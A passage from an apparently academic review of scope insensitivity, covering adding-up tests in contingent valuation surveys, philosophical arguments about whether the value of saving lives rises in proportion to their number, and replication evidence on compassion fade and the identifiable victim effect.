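The adding-up test does check the size of the difference. Diamond, who proposed it, gave the example of the Clark Fork River in Montana, where researchers had asked separate groups to value a partial and a complete clean-up. Suppose the averages were $60 and $90. In the test, a third group is told that the government has already committed itself to the partial clean-up and that each household will pay $60 for it. These people then say how much more they would pay for a complete clean-up.

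A consistent person should offer $30. If the partial clean-up is worth exactly $60 to them, paying $60 for a half-clean river leaves them as well off as they were with the dirty one. If the complete clean-up is worth $90, paying $90 for a clean river does the same. Someone who has already paid $60 for the half-clean river should therefore be willing to pay at most $30 more to finish the job. If the third group instead offers $55, the two parts add up to $115 but the whole is valued at only $90, and the survey fails the test.

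The test doesn't require values to rise in proportion to scope. The second half of the river can be worth far less than the first, as long as people who already have the first half also offer far less for the second. This makes the test a good way to check whether diminishing value explains a weak response to scope. If people offer nearly the same for the whole river as for half because they care little about the other half, they should offer little for that other half when it is the only thing on sale. If they offer another $55 for it, diminishing value can't be the reason.

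Carson's complaint about strong assumptions applies mainly to an earlier calculation, in which Diamond estimated, without a third group, how large the effect in the bird survey should be. It assumed that saving birds from oil is equivalent to adding the same number of birds to the population, and many people would disagree. Asking a third group removes the need for this assumption, but it is difficult in practice because respondents have to imagine that they already have one improvement and are already paying for it.

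### The dispute over river and lake quality

William Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train argued in 2012 that a scope effect is adequate only if the values of the parts add up to the value of the whole. They applied this adding-up test to a survey by Chapman and colleagues, which had valued a larger and a smaller package of environmental improvements, and concluded that the implied value of the improvements found only in the larger package was the wrong size. Chapman and colleagues objected that the test needs three versions of a survey and theirs had two.

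By then the critics had run their own test. In *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2015) gave Chapman's questionnaire to new respondents and added three versions to get values for the whole package and for each of four successive parts. Respondents valued the whole at $201, but the values for the four parts added up to $610. Desvousges and colleagues concluded that either contingent valuation had not produced truthful answers or people's preferences did not fit standard economic theory.

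John Whitehead, an economist who has spent much of his career on such surveys, obtained their data. *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations"* (Whitehead, 2017) first objects that the questionnaire never told people they already had the earlier parts and had paid for them. Respondents may then have priced each part as if it were the only one on offer. Economic theory predicts that such prices will add up to more than the price of the whole, because each part can partly substitute for the others. This is a sound objection to the test, but it doesn't establish that substitution could triple the total.

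He also objects to the quality of the answers. Each person said yes or no to one price between $10 and $405. Fewer people should agree as the price rises, yet 61 per cent accepted the whole package at $45 and 69 per cent at $80. All five versions had reversals. Only 172 people valued the whole package, and they were split across six prices, so chance could easily produce such reversals.

Desvousges and colleagues had dealt with the reversals by using the Turnbull estimator. This method pools neighbouring prices until the share of yes answers no longer rises with price, then counts people as willing to pay no more than the highest price their answers support. For example, if 60 per cent would pay $50 and 30 per cent would pay $100, the 30 per cent in between count as $50 each. Whitehead instead fitted smooth curves to the same answers and reached different conclusions.

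| Method | Sum of the parts minus the whole | Adding-up test |
|---|---|---|
| Turnbull estimator | $409 | Fails |
| Mean from a curve that allows negative values | $168 | Passes |
| Mean from the same curve, positive values only | $680 | Fails |
| Median from a curve based on the logarithm of price | $187 | Passes |

In every row, the values of the parts sum to more than the value of the whole. Even with the first method under which the survey passes, the parts total about $420 and the whole about $250. The survey passes because the margins of error are too wide to rule out equality, which doesn't show that the values add up. Whitehead himself attributes the result to poor data.

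Desvousges and colleagues replied in 2020 with a list of 12 mistakes in the published version of Whitehead's comment. Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, admits to one of them. He had treated two estimates as equal because their confidence intervals overlapped, but estimates with overlapping intervals can still differ significantly. He then recalculated the interval for the whole package with a method better suited to noisy data. The new interval, $234 to $2,062, included his estimate of $1,114 for the parts, but an interval that wide would have included almost any plausible total. The original survey by Chapman and colleagues, which used in-person interviews and a much better sample, gives an interval of only $237 to $320 for the same package.

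Whitehead's critics also raised a valid concern about negative values. One of the passing methods assumes that some people would have to be paid to accept cleaner water, and in his simulation 77 per cent of the estimates for one of the four parts were below zero. He defends the assumption by arguing that some people may see a clean-up as wasteful government interference. When he set the negative average for that part to zero, the survey still passed, again with a wide interval.

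Both sides had an interest in the dispute. According to Whitehead, BP funded the work by Desvousges and colleagues after its Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. Whitehead himself had been a consultant to the State of Florida on damages from the same spill. The exchange provides no convincing evidence that survey responses either pass or fail the adding-up test. Whitehead adds that laboratory researchers have had trouble getting values to add up even for ordinary market goods. If so, the problem may lie in how people value packages of any kind, which a better environmental survey would not fix.

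### How often surveys fail

Carson listed more than 30 studies in which separate groups gave significantly different values for different sizes of a good. In 19 of them, much of the value came from people who would never use the good. These results refute the claim that survey answers never vary with the size of the good. But his list includes studies that found a difference between only some of the sizes, and he accepted a significance level of 10 per cent.

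Later counts look worse for the method. Desvousges, Mathews and Train found in 2012 that only a little over a third of scope studies passed outright, although they put studies with any insignificant comparison in a separate "mixed" category. In *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, published in a book that BP largely funded, Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017) found that 27 of 59 studies of nonuse values failed an external scope test, as did 7 of 11 studies of forests. A failure rate of 46 per cent shows that insensitivity is not inevitable, but it is too common to be the isolated accident that Carson described. Sample size also affects these counts, since some small surveys will have missed a real effect and some large ones will have passed by detecting a trivial one.

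Carson and his colleagues also provide indirect evidence. In 616 cases, they compared survey values with estimates from people's actual behaviour, such as what they spend on travel to a park, and found a correlation of between 0.83 and 0.98. This shows that survey values can separate more valuable goods from less valuable ones. It is weaker evidence that people distinguish 2,000 birds from 200,000, and survey values cannot be compared with behaviour for a good that nobody uses or buys.

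Whether a survey passes can also depend on the statistical method. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed 120 sets of answers to single yes-or-no questions from 51 published studies. These allowed 52 tests in which theory predicts which of two groups will offer more. Depending on the method, between 26 and 73 per cent of the tests showed a significant difference in the predicted direction. With clean textbook data, by contrast, all the methods gave nearly the same average, between $18 and $21.

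Only 9 of the 52 tests concerned scope, so these percentages are not pass rates for scope tests. With one common method, 4 of the 9 passed. Most of the others concerned health risks, the timing of payments, or the gap between real and hypothetical offers. But the percentages differ for a reason that applies to all 52 tests, which is that the Turnbull estimator and a similar method smooth away reversals in the answers. This produces smaller margins of error and makes differences look more certain.

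A survey passes a scope test when two values differ significantly, and passes an adding-up test when they don't. Noisy data therefore make a scope test harder to pass and an adding-up test easier. The Turnbull estimator, which helped Desvousges and colleagues to show that values failed to add up, would also help a defender of such surveys to pass a scope test. Whitehead and colleagues recommend that researchers report several methods and use larger samples.

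### Seeing the Amazon

If vague descriptions make people respond weakly to scale, a vivid and accurate presentation should strengthen the response. Chung (*Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, 2025) showed 246 people in London, most of them students, a nine-minute tour of the Amazon rainforest. About half wore a virtual-reality headset in a room heated to 32°C and scented like wet soil. The others watched the same material as a video on a tablet. The tour ended with satellite views of two conservation programmes, one to protect 20 per cent of the forest and the other 50 per cent. The participants then said how much they would give to each.

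Average offers rose from £7.20 to £12.76 with virtual reality and from £6.27 to £10.49 with video. Chung calculates elasticities of 0.588 and 0.576, a difference well within the margin of error. Half the participants knew that one of their two offers, picked at random, would become a real donation. They offered about a fifth as much as people whose offers were hypothetical, but their elasticities were not much lower (0.584 against 0.616 with virtual reality, and 0.528 against 0.639 with video). Making the offers hypothetical seems to have increased their size far more than it changed the response to scale.

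These elasticities are many times the 0.02 of the bird survey, but the two studies used different kinds of test. Every participant in London valued both programmes, which makes it an internal test, and some may have offered more for the larger programme simply to be consistent. Chung randomised the order of the programmes and found no significant effect of order. This doesn't remove the problem, because participants had seen both programmes on the tour before anyone made an offer. The experiment therefore didn't test whether people who saw only the larger programme would give more than people who saw only the smaller one.

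Internal tests still provide some information. Carson describes a Californian survey in which people valued three successive rises in the level of Mono Lake. They valued the second rise more than the first, but the third much less than either, because it would topple many of the rock towers the lake is famous for. They can't have been just adding money each time the water rose. In the Amazon study, the larger programme was better in every respect, so careful thought and a simple wish to be consistent would both have produced higher offers.

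The experiment also does not show that pictures improved the answers. Chung had no group that read an ordinary written description, so the elasticity might have been just as high without the tour. The best evidence that presentation matters is a difference within the virtual-reality group. The estimated elasticity was 0.01 among people who reported the weakest feeling of being in the forest and 0.75 among those who reported the strongest. Being emotionally moved made no significant difference. This pattern fits Carson's view better than a theory in which emotion determines how much people will pay, although people who pay close attention may both feel more present and notice the percentages.

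## Whether value should rise in proportion to the number of people

The people who toured the Amazon in Chung's experiment raised their offers far more steeply than the Atlanta shoppers did, though still not in proportion to the area of forest. Calling either response a mistake requires a standard for how much better the larger outcome is. *If I look at the mass I will never act* (Slovic, 2007) offers two. Under the first, every life has equal value, so saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one, and a graph of value against lives is a straight line. The second allows for very large losses that threaten the survival of a whole community, as a genocide does. The graph should then bend upwards, because later deaths do more damage than earlier ones.

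The graph of value against the number of people can also flatten as the number rises, as it does in psychophysical numbing. In his 2024 essay, Slovic sees "profound incoherence" in that curve.

The best-known popular statement of the proportional view is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Scope Insensitivity* (2007), published on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning. Yudkowsky describes the studies of the birds and the Ontario lakes and attributes the answers to judgement by prototype. LessWrong's summary of the topic says that saving 200,000 birds is "two orders of magnitude more effective" than saving 2,000. That is true if effectiveness means the number of birds saved, but the number alone doesn't show that the outcome is a hundred times as good.

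### The argument for a straight line

Let V(n) be the value of saving n people from death. The argument has three premises:

1. It makes no difference who the people are, so V depends only on how many there are.
2. Saving one more person always adds the same amount, v, however many others are saved.
3. Saving nobody is worth nothing.

It follows that V(1) = v, V(2) = 2v and, in general, V(n) = nv.

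Nearly all the dispute is about premise 2. Slovic infers from the equal value of lives that value should rise in a straight line with the number of people saved, but a curve can also treat people equally. If V(n) is the square root of n, saving any 100 people is worth 10 and saving any 400 is worth 20, and nobody in the larger group is "the 400th person" whose life counts for less.

The upward curve can be reconciled with the straight line. Suppose the last 1,000 speakers of a language are in danger. If they all die, the world loses 1,000 lives and a language. Counting the language as a separate loss makes the graph jump at the end, even though every life has the same value.

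With animals, a person may care only about whether the population survives. Someone who thinks this way about waterfowl could reasonably offer the same amount to prevent 2,000 deaths as to prevent 200,000, since neither loss threatens a population of 8.5 million. But that amount should be close to zero, and the shoppers offered about $80.

### One disaster or two

The best argument against a flattening curve is that it makes the total badness of deaths depend on how they are grouped. Suppose the badness of a disaster is the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.32, the exponent from the experiment on war deaths.

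| | Proportional badness | Badness with exponent 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| One disaster with 200 deaths | 200 | 5.4 |
| Two disasters with 100 deaths each | 200 | 8.7 |
| One disaster with 800 deaths | 800 | 8.5 |

On the curve, 200 deaths are 60 per cent worse in two disasters of 100 than in a single disaster, even if the same people die in the same way. Someone who followed the curve would rather let 800 people die in one disaster than let 200 die in two disasters of 100. They would also need a rule for when to count two disasters as one. If a second wave hits a ferry ten minutes after the first, how bad the deaths are shouldn't depend on whether a newspaper reports one accident or two.

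Only a straight line avoids this problem completely. If grouping makes no difference, 200 deaths together must be exactly as bad as 200 separate accidents with one death each, which is 200 times as bad as one death. An upward curve has the opposite problem, because it makes the single disaster worse than the separate accidents. A single disaster can be worse if it also does other harm, such as destroying a community, but that harm then explains the difference.

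A defender of the flattening curve can reply that it should apply to the total number of deaths everywhere, not to each disaster separately. How deaths are grouped into disasters then stops mattering, but the curve also becomes almost straight over a few hundred deaths. Once a million people have died, the 200th further death adds only about 0.01 per cent less badness than the first. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas make a related point about theories on which the value of a world is not just the sum of the value of the lives in it. They argue that the real background population may be large enough for such theories to have much the same practical implications as simple addition.

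The reply also fails to justify the answers about the Rwandan refugee camps. Saving 4,500 people reduces total deaths by 4,500 whether they live in the small camp or the large one, yet most of the students who had a preference chose the small camp. A curve that applies to total deaths gives no reason for that preference, although the preference would make sense if the aid kept a community alive in the small camp.

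### Whether numbers count at all

Everything so far assumes that it is worse if more people die. The philosopher John Taurek denied this in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). In his example, someone owns a life-saving drug. David needs all of it to survive, while five strangers each need only a fifth. Most people think the owner should save the five, because five deaths are worse than one. Taurek has David ask, "Worse for whom?" David's death would be worse for David, the other deaths would be worse for the five, and none of the six would lose more than one life.

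Taurek also argues that if the drug were David's, David would do nothing wrong by using it himself. Taurek infers that another owner may give it to David, so there can't be a general duty to save the five. If he had no special ties to anyone, Taurek would flip a coin to give each person an even chance, even with fifty people on one side. He would save five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because they are worth more to him. But a person's loss matters to him because of what it means to that person, which doesn't change when others die as well.

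Derek Parfit (1978) replied in *Innumerate Ethics* that David may save himself because the life at stake is his own, a reason that a bystander doesn't have. Similarly, a man might be allowed to keep his arm rather than save a stranger's life, but a third party who can save either one stranger's arm or another's life should save the life.

Parfit also defended adding up suffering across people. Fifty headaches in one person's life involve more suffering than one headache, even though the person never feels all fifty at once. If pains at different times can add up without anyone feeling the total, it is hard to see why pains in different people can't. He ended with an appeal to equality: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

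Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, shows that this last step doesn't follow. He compares the two philosophers' views to voting rules. Majority rule lets the larger side win, while unanimity rule gives every voter a veto, so neither side can outvote the other. Both rules treat voters equally, because swapping two voters' names never changes the result. To get from equality to "more count for more", Parfit needs the further principle that one extra person can break a tie, and Taurek rejects it. Muñoz also points out that Taurek wouldn't let anyone die needlessly. A rescuer who can save both Bob and Cait with no extra sacrifice must not save only Bob. So even Taurek's view doesn't support indifference between a programme and a larger one that saves the same people plus others.

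Moral uncertainty is another reason not to favour the smaller group. Saving the many is permissible even if Taurek is right, whereas saving the few may be a serious mistake if he is wrong. *Never just save the few* uses this kind of reasoning to conclude that even people who doubt that numbers count should never simply choose the few, though it does not rule out a lottery.

*Save the Five* makes a more ambitious argument from a premise that Taurek's followers could accept: we should improve a person's chance of survival if it affects nobody else. In its example, a die roll has put one of six people on a smaller island and the other five on a larger one, and the rescuers don't know who is where. They have a separate switch for each person. The first setting saves that person only if they are on the smaller island, a one-in-six chance, and the second saves them only if they are on the larger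 island, a five-in-six chance. Each switch should clearly be on the second setting. But putting all six switches on that setting amounts to sending the rescue ship to the larger island and saving the five.

A follower of Taurek can answer that the case changes once the rescuers know who is where. But public programmes seldom save people whom anyone could name in advance. Taurek himself agreed that a coast guard captain might have a duty to sail to the larger group, if everyone with a claim on the ship would have accepted that policy before knowing where they would be.

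Comparing each person's chance of survival can also support valuing lives in proportion to their number, without adding one person's loss to another's. Suppose 10,000 people face death. A planner can save 100 of them, picked at random, or take a 75 per cent chance of saving 200 and a 25 per cent chance of saving nobody. Each person has a 1 per cent chance of survival with the safe option and 1.5 per cent with the gamble, so each has reason to prefer the gamble. But if value rises with the number saved to the power of 0.32, saving 200 people is worth only 1.25 times as much as saving 100. A planner who multiplies value by probability would then score the gamble at 0.94 against 1 for the safe option, and so overrule everyone. This can't happen if value rises in proportion to the number saved. The argument depends on people caring only about their own survival. If they also wanted their community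 to survive, they might all prefer the safe option.

### Small harms and great ones

Simple addition has less welcome results when the harms differ in severity. Alastair Norcross (1997), in *Comparing harms*, discusses a vast number of people with minor headaches, and whether sparing them could outweigh an innocent person's life. Many people think that no number of headaches could be as bad as a death. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that most of these people are already committed to the opposite view by two other judgements:

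1. One death is better than a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of five million people, which would kill five of them on average.
2. That risk for each of the five million is better than a day-long moderate headache for each of them.

Together, these two judgements imply that one death is better than five million headaches. The second judgement is easier to dispute. Many people would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to avoid a day of pain, but each would be deciding only for themselves. Someone who accepts that risk for all five million people knows that about five of them will die.

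The inference also depends on transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The philosopher Larry Temkin doubts that this always holds. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes his example of a series of pains that starts with two years of torture, with each pain slightly milder than the last but much longer. Each step seems to make things worse, but the series ends with a mild hangnail that lasts for thousands of years, and Temkin is sure that this is better than the torture. He concludes that philosophers must seriously rethink what it means for one outcome to be better than another.

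Neither side of this dispute does much to justify a weak response to numbers of deaths. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation, notes that comparing larger and smaller groups with the same affliction, as studies of scope neglect do, differs from adding up mild discomforts until they outweigh extreme suffering. Someone can believe that no number of headaches is as bad as one death and still think that 200 deaths are twice as bad as 100. Parfit, too, allowed that one person facing a great harm might have a more urgent claim than any number of people facing much smaller harms, but he insisted that numbers count when the harms are equal.

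### A ceiling on value

If value rises in proportion to numbers without limit, tiny chances of vast outcomes can dominate every decision. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion people would save 1,000 on average, so someone who goes by such averages must prefer it to saving 900 people for certain. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, uses "fanaticism" for the general view that any good outcome, however large, is worth less than a tiny chance of some far greater one.

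A ceiling on value prevents this. For example, let the value of saving n people be:

V(n) = n ÷ (1 + n/10,000,000,000)

Under this formula, total value can never exceed that of 10 billion lives, so the gamble is worth less than a hundredth of one life. At ordinary scales the formula is almost a straight line, and saving 200,000 people is worth 99.998 times as much as saving 2,000. To fit the Atlanta averages of $80 and $88, the ceiling for birds would have to be so low that no number of birds could be worth more than about 200 times as much as one bird. A limit chosen to rule out such gambles therefore doesn't justify the shoppers' answers.

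One objection to the ceiling is that, if it applies to everyone who ever lives, the value of a rescue today depends on how many people lived in the distant past or live in remote galaxies. Russell examines this kind of objection in two arguments for fanaticism. Another way to avoid fanaticism is to let value rise in proportion to the number of people but give very small probabilities less weight than multiplication would, though this gives up a standard rule for decisions under risk.

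### Whether intuitions about huge numbers are evidence

Many objections to simple addition rest on a strong feeling that its results are absurd. One is the Repugnant Conclusion, Parfit's name for the claim that, for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. The philosophers John Broome and Michael Huemer think we shouldn't trust our reactions to such cases. Broome writes that "these numbers are beyond intuition", referring to tens of billions of people, and thinks we have to rely on theory instead.

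In *Intuitions about large number cases*, Theron Pummer (2013) tests this argument on the claim that enough minute-long hangnail pains, each felt by a different person, would be worse than one person being tortured for two years. Many people are sure that this is false. Pummer grants that nobody can properly imagine billions of years of hangnail pain, and asks what we would think if we could. A year of such pain contains about 525,000 one-minute pains, which he believes we can imagine. So he compares the torture with 4 years of hangnail pain, then 8, and so on up to 128. If some larger amount would seem worse than the torture, our confidence should start to fall as the number grows. He finds that for many people it doesn't, and infers that they would still think the torture worse even if they could imagine any number of hangnail pains.

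However, 128 years may be far below the amount at which confidence should fall. Pummer considers the judgement that 10,000 hangnail pains are worse than one second of torture. At that rate, it would take about 1.2 million years of hangnail pain to match two years of torture, and 128 years is about 0.01 per cent of that. We would therefore expect confidence to stay steady up to 128 years whether or not enough hangnail pain would eventually outweigh the torture. Pummer answers that the rate doesn't hold, because many people reject it once the torture lasts for minutes or hours. That fairly describes their intuitions, but people who can't feel the difference between a million pains and a billion might react in the same way.

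Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, concludes that scope insensitivity in surveys does not support Broome and Huemer. There is good reason to be cautious about applying the survey results to philosophers' judgements, because the Atlanta shoppers set a price after seeing one number, while a philosopher compares two outcomes side by side, and people generally use numbers better when they have something to compare them with. The grouping argument also doesn't depend on an intuitive grasp of billions, since it works equally well with two deaths, which are no worse in two accidents than in one.

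### Prices, values and plain mistakes

How good an outcome is doesn't determine how much anyone should pay for it. Parfit's reply to Taurek shows that people may give their own interests some priority without thinking that their loss is worse than a stranger's. A shopper could believe that saving 200,000 birds is a hundred times as good as saving 2,000 and still offer $80 for either, because $80 seems a fair contribution or is all the household can spare. A better test of what the shopper thinks of the outcomes would be to ask which programme should get a fixed sum of someone else's money. A limited budget couldn't then explain choosing the smaller programme or having no preference.

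Valuing each additional person less is a mistake on the proportional standard but not on every standard, since someone may sincerely accept a ceiling or a curve and its consequences. Valuing a larger rescue less than a smaller one is much harder to defend. If a programme saves everyone a smaller one would, plus other people, and the two are otherwise the same, it is better on the straight line and on both kinds of curve, and even Taurek would choose it. Contradictory rankings are also a mistake on any standard, because a rater who reverses the order between separate and joint evaluation must be wrong at least once.

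The bird survey can't show that any individual shopper contradicted themselves, because each saw only one number. A donor who pays less for a larger rescue doesn't necessarily value it less, since they may think that private charity should fund small appeals and the government should fund large ones. But that belief wouldn't justify rating the larger rescue as doing less good.

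## Whether concern levels off or falls as victims multiply

Some psychologists believe that people often give less to help two children than to help one. This pattern, called compassion fade, has a scope elasticity below 0, whereas psychophysical numbing has one between 0 and 1.

Compassion fade is easy to confuse with the identifiable victim effect, a tendency to give more to a person with a name and a face than to people who appear only as a statistic. An appeal for one child usually shows a photograph, while an appeal for a million children usually gives a number. If the first appeal raises more money, the reason could be the smaller number of victims or the photograph.

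### One child or two

*Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) separated the effect of the number of victims from the effect of identifying them by giving a name and photograph for every child. In the first experiment, 208 students at a Swedish university read an appeal for Rokia, a seven-year-old girl, Moussa, a nine-year-old boy, or both, all described as at risk of starvation, and said how much they would give, up to 70 kronor. In the second, 168 students who had just earned 70 kronor could donate real money by putting coins in an envelope. Two further experiments added groups of eight children, and one of those experiments also described some groups as families.

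| Average gift in kronor | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical gifts, 208 students | 37.7 | 26.3 | |
| Real gifts, 168 students | 24.5 | 21.5 | |
| Real gifts, 107 students who each saw all three sizes | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Hypothetical gifts, 131 students, unrelated children | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| The same experiment, children of one family | | 32.9 | 32.1 |

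Whenever the children were unrelated, the total fell as their number rose. In the first experiment it fell by 30 per cent, an elasticity of about −0.5. With real money it fell by only 12 per cent, which is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, one that ignores the possibility that two children might attract more money than one. A two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.10.

Västfjäll and colleagues think that feelings explain why donations fall as the number of children rises. Students felt better about donating to one child than to two (3.7 against 3.3 in the first experiment, on a scale from −1 to 5), and once the researchers adjusted for this, the number of children no longer had a significant effect on gifts. But in the experiment with real money, students rated their feelings after putting their donation in the envelope, so a generous gift could have caused the good feeling.

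The third experiment avoids this problem because the researchers recorded students' facial muscle activity while they looked at the photographs. The muscle that produces a smile was most active for one child (0.41 in standardised units) and much less active for two (0.12) or eight (0.09). The muscle that produces a frown showed no significant trend. The researchers used smiling as a measure of compassion, but they accept that it may partly reflect the pleasure people expect from helping. That would make the result closer to Kahneman and Knetsch's moral satisfaction than to sympathy.

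In the fourth experiment, donations no longer fell when the researchers put the children in one photograph and called them a family. Eight children then received 32.1 kronor instead of 20.0. Västfjäll and colleagues conclude that people respond to a family as a single unit, as they do to an individual. However, the students also rated the family of eight as needier than the eight unrelated children, and each group had only about 26 students. The family of eight also received almost exactly what one child did, so gifts still did not rise with the number of children.

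In a fifth experiment, the researchers asked 559 students in Oregon to choose between two responses to a leaking chemical train. Option A would kill either 40 or 60 people, with equal chances. Option B had an even chance of killing 150 people and otherwise killed nobody or, depending on the version, one, two or three named engineers. About half the students chose B when it might kill nobody, but only 34 per cent did when the better outcome was the death of one engineer, John Davis. With two engineers it was 33 per cent, and with three it was 40 per cent. The rise with three engineers would fit compassion fade, but it was not significant. The large drop when John Davis was added has a simpler explanation, since many students said they liked B because everyone might survive, and his death removed that possibility.

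### Repeating the experiments with more people

In the best-known study of how a single victim affects giving, *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), people gave more after reading about one starving African child than after reading statistics about millions. Teaching people about this inconsistency reduced gifts to the child but did not increase gifts to the victims described by statistics.

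*The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) points out that the two appeals differed in much more than the number of victims. The appeal for the child included a photograph, told a story and explained how a gift would help her. The other appeal listed facts in bullet points, covered adults as well as children, and had no photograph or explanation of what the money would do.

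Hart and colleagues removed these differences in an experiment with 1,085 Americans. Participants read the same story about either Rokia or "girls across the East African country of Kenya", with a photograph of a child, a map or no picture. They then said how much they would give to charity if they won $50 in a draw. The number of victims had no detectable effect on their offers (p = 0.96), feelings, support for government aid or willingness to volunteer. The picture made no significant difference either. In another experiment, with 924 Americans, appeals for one named mother, five named mothers or millions of mothers did equally well, as did an appeal that combined one mother with the statistics.

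Neither experiment was an exact repeat of the 2007 study, and the gifts were conditional promises. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2024) repeated and extended the original and found no support for the effect. According to FORRT's catalogue of replications, identifying the victim explained 0.0 per cent of the variation in the results, with a margin of error reaching 0.3 per cent.

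Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov's 2005 work comparing one sick child with a group of eight has not held up well either. They found that people offered more to a single child when they knew the child's name, age and face, but that the same details did not increase offers to a group. When other researchers repeated one of the experiments with 1,835 Americans, neither the number of children nor the details made a significant difference. But the participants had an imaginary $5 to give, and many offered all of it, which left little room for differences to show.

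Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, found a difference in the opposite direction. The team included Slovic and Västfjäll, who had reported falling compassion in earlier work. They were testing Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne's 2011 theory that people suppress their feelings for a group when they expect helping it to be costly. In Cameron and Payne's experiment, 120 people read about one or eight children in Darfur, and eight children aroused less compassion than one only among people who expected to be asked for money.

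Hagman and colleagues used the same materials with 1,177 Americans. People felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected a request for money, and their mood worsened more after seeing eight. The number of children explained about 2 per cent of the variation in compassion. Donations from an imaginary $25 did not differ significantly, however, which is difficult to explain if feeling alone determines how much people give.

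Some later experiments have found compassion fade. In *The effects of embodying wildlife in virtual reality on conservation behaviors*, people who watched one sea turtle in danger gave an average of $2.90 to turtle conservation, and those who watched seven gave $1.86. But the experiment had only 60 participants. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* also reports the effect for animals, but only among people who did not consider themselves environmentalists.

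### What the pooled results compare

In *The identifiable victim effect*, Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled 41 studies that compared identified victims with anonymous ones. The correlation between identification and helping was 0.05, so identification explained about 0.25 per cent of the variation in help. The effect was reliable mainly for a single victim, and in studies with features such as a photograph of a poor child.

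An effect this small is within FORRT's margin of error for the replication by Maier and colleagues. Hart and colleagues would probably also have missed it, since their samples gave them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.11. The failed replications therefore rule out a large effect but not the tiny one in the pooled data. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than null ones, is a better reason to doubt the tiny effect. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the studies in Lee and Feeley's review and allowed for this bias, the correlation fell to 0.002.

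In *Helping one or helping many*, Butts and colleagues (2019) studied compassion fade by combining 95 samples, totalling 13,259 people, and comparing responses to smaller and larger groups of victims. People said they would help larger groups less, and they did help them less. They also expected less pleasure from helping a larger group and thought their help would have less impact. But group size had no significant effect on empathic concern, the feeling for the victims themselves, which, if correct, makes "compassion fade" a slightly misleading name.

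Part of the fall could also come from what donors expect their money to achieve, even if their compassion doesn't weaken. Someone with 20 kronor to give may think it will feed one child for several days but make no visible difference to eight. Even if the money would do as much good in total when split among eight, a donor who wants to solve somebody's problem may prefer to help the single child.

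Meier (2023) notes in *Compassion for all* that the review leaves out experiments in which people compared groups of different sizes. Donors often make such comparisons. On the fundraising website GoFundMe, they can browse a grid of appeals, each with a picture. Meier used software to count the people in the pictures of 64,024 appeals and related the count to the money raised, adjusting for the type of appeal and the text of its description. None of 256 statistical models showed a significant fall in money raised as the number of people increased. Among appeals that pictured at most 12 people, each additional person was associated with about $25 more in most of the models. The average appeal raised $4,390.

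The people in the picture are not necessarily the people who benefit, so these data show how donors react to the number of people in a photograph more than how they value helping more people. The appeals may also differ in ways that the adjustments did not account for. According to a summary of Meier's study by ERNOP (2025), a network of philanthropy researchers, giving peaked at six people and was lower for larger groups.

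These results make it unlikely that a second victim usually lowers the total. The total fell in some small experiments and in the pooled results of Butts and colleagues, but it stayed flat in most large experiments, and Hagman and colleagues found that feelings rose. A flat total is still a weak response to scale, since the Americans who read about girls across Kenya offered no more than those who read about one girl.

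### The flood budget

Most of these experiments involve either no more than eight victims or millions. Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026), in *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, covered the range from one person to more than 10,000. In 2019 they asked 25 people living in the UK to imagine being a government minister with money to prevent deaths from floods. Each participant could give between £0 and £100,000 to each of 12 projects, six at home and six abroad. Participants were told to avoid unnecessary spending because other worthy causes could use the money.

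The amount per life fell steeply, but the amount per project rose.

| People saved in the UK | Average amount per life | Average amount for the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £13,175 | £13,175 |
| 5 | £2,972 | £14,860 |
| 32 | £721 | about £23,100 |
| 10,812 | £7.04 | about £76,100 |

Between the smallest and the largest project, the elasticity is ln(76,100/13,175) ÷ ln(10,812), or about 0.19, close to the 0.22 and 0.23 from the surveys on drinking water and road injuries. On average, each tenfold increase in the number of people added about £13,800 to the total, so the spending shows no sign of compassion fade.

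The figure of 0.19 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the budget cap kept the elasticity from exceeding 0.22. If everyone had given the full £100,000 to save 10,812 people, the average would have been only 7.6 times the amount for one person.

Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler reply that the amount per life was already falling at small numbers, where only two or three of the 25 participants gave the maximum. From one to 32 people, the elasticity of the average gift is about 0.16, although the cap would have allowed up to 0.58. But two gifts of £100,000 account for £8,000 of the £13,175 average for one life, and anyone who gives the maximum to save one person cannot give more to save 32. If the same two people gave the maximum in both cases, the elasticity among the other 23 was about 0.31. If the same three did, it was about 0.65 among the other 22. Most participants' giving may therefore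 have risen considerably more with the number of lives than the average did, and an experiment without a cap would be needed to find out.

### Headlines in the scanner

The same 25 people also read 200 short headlines while a scanner recorded changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity. Each headline included a number of people, a country and a cause of danger, all adapted from real events. After two seconds, the word "ALIVE" or "DEAD" appeared beneath it. Another 100 headlines were about credits the participant might lose. The credits were entries in a lottery for two £50 prizes.

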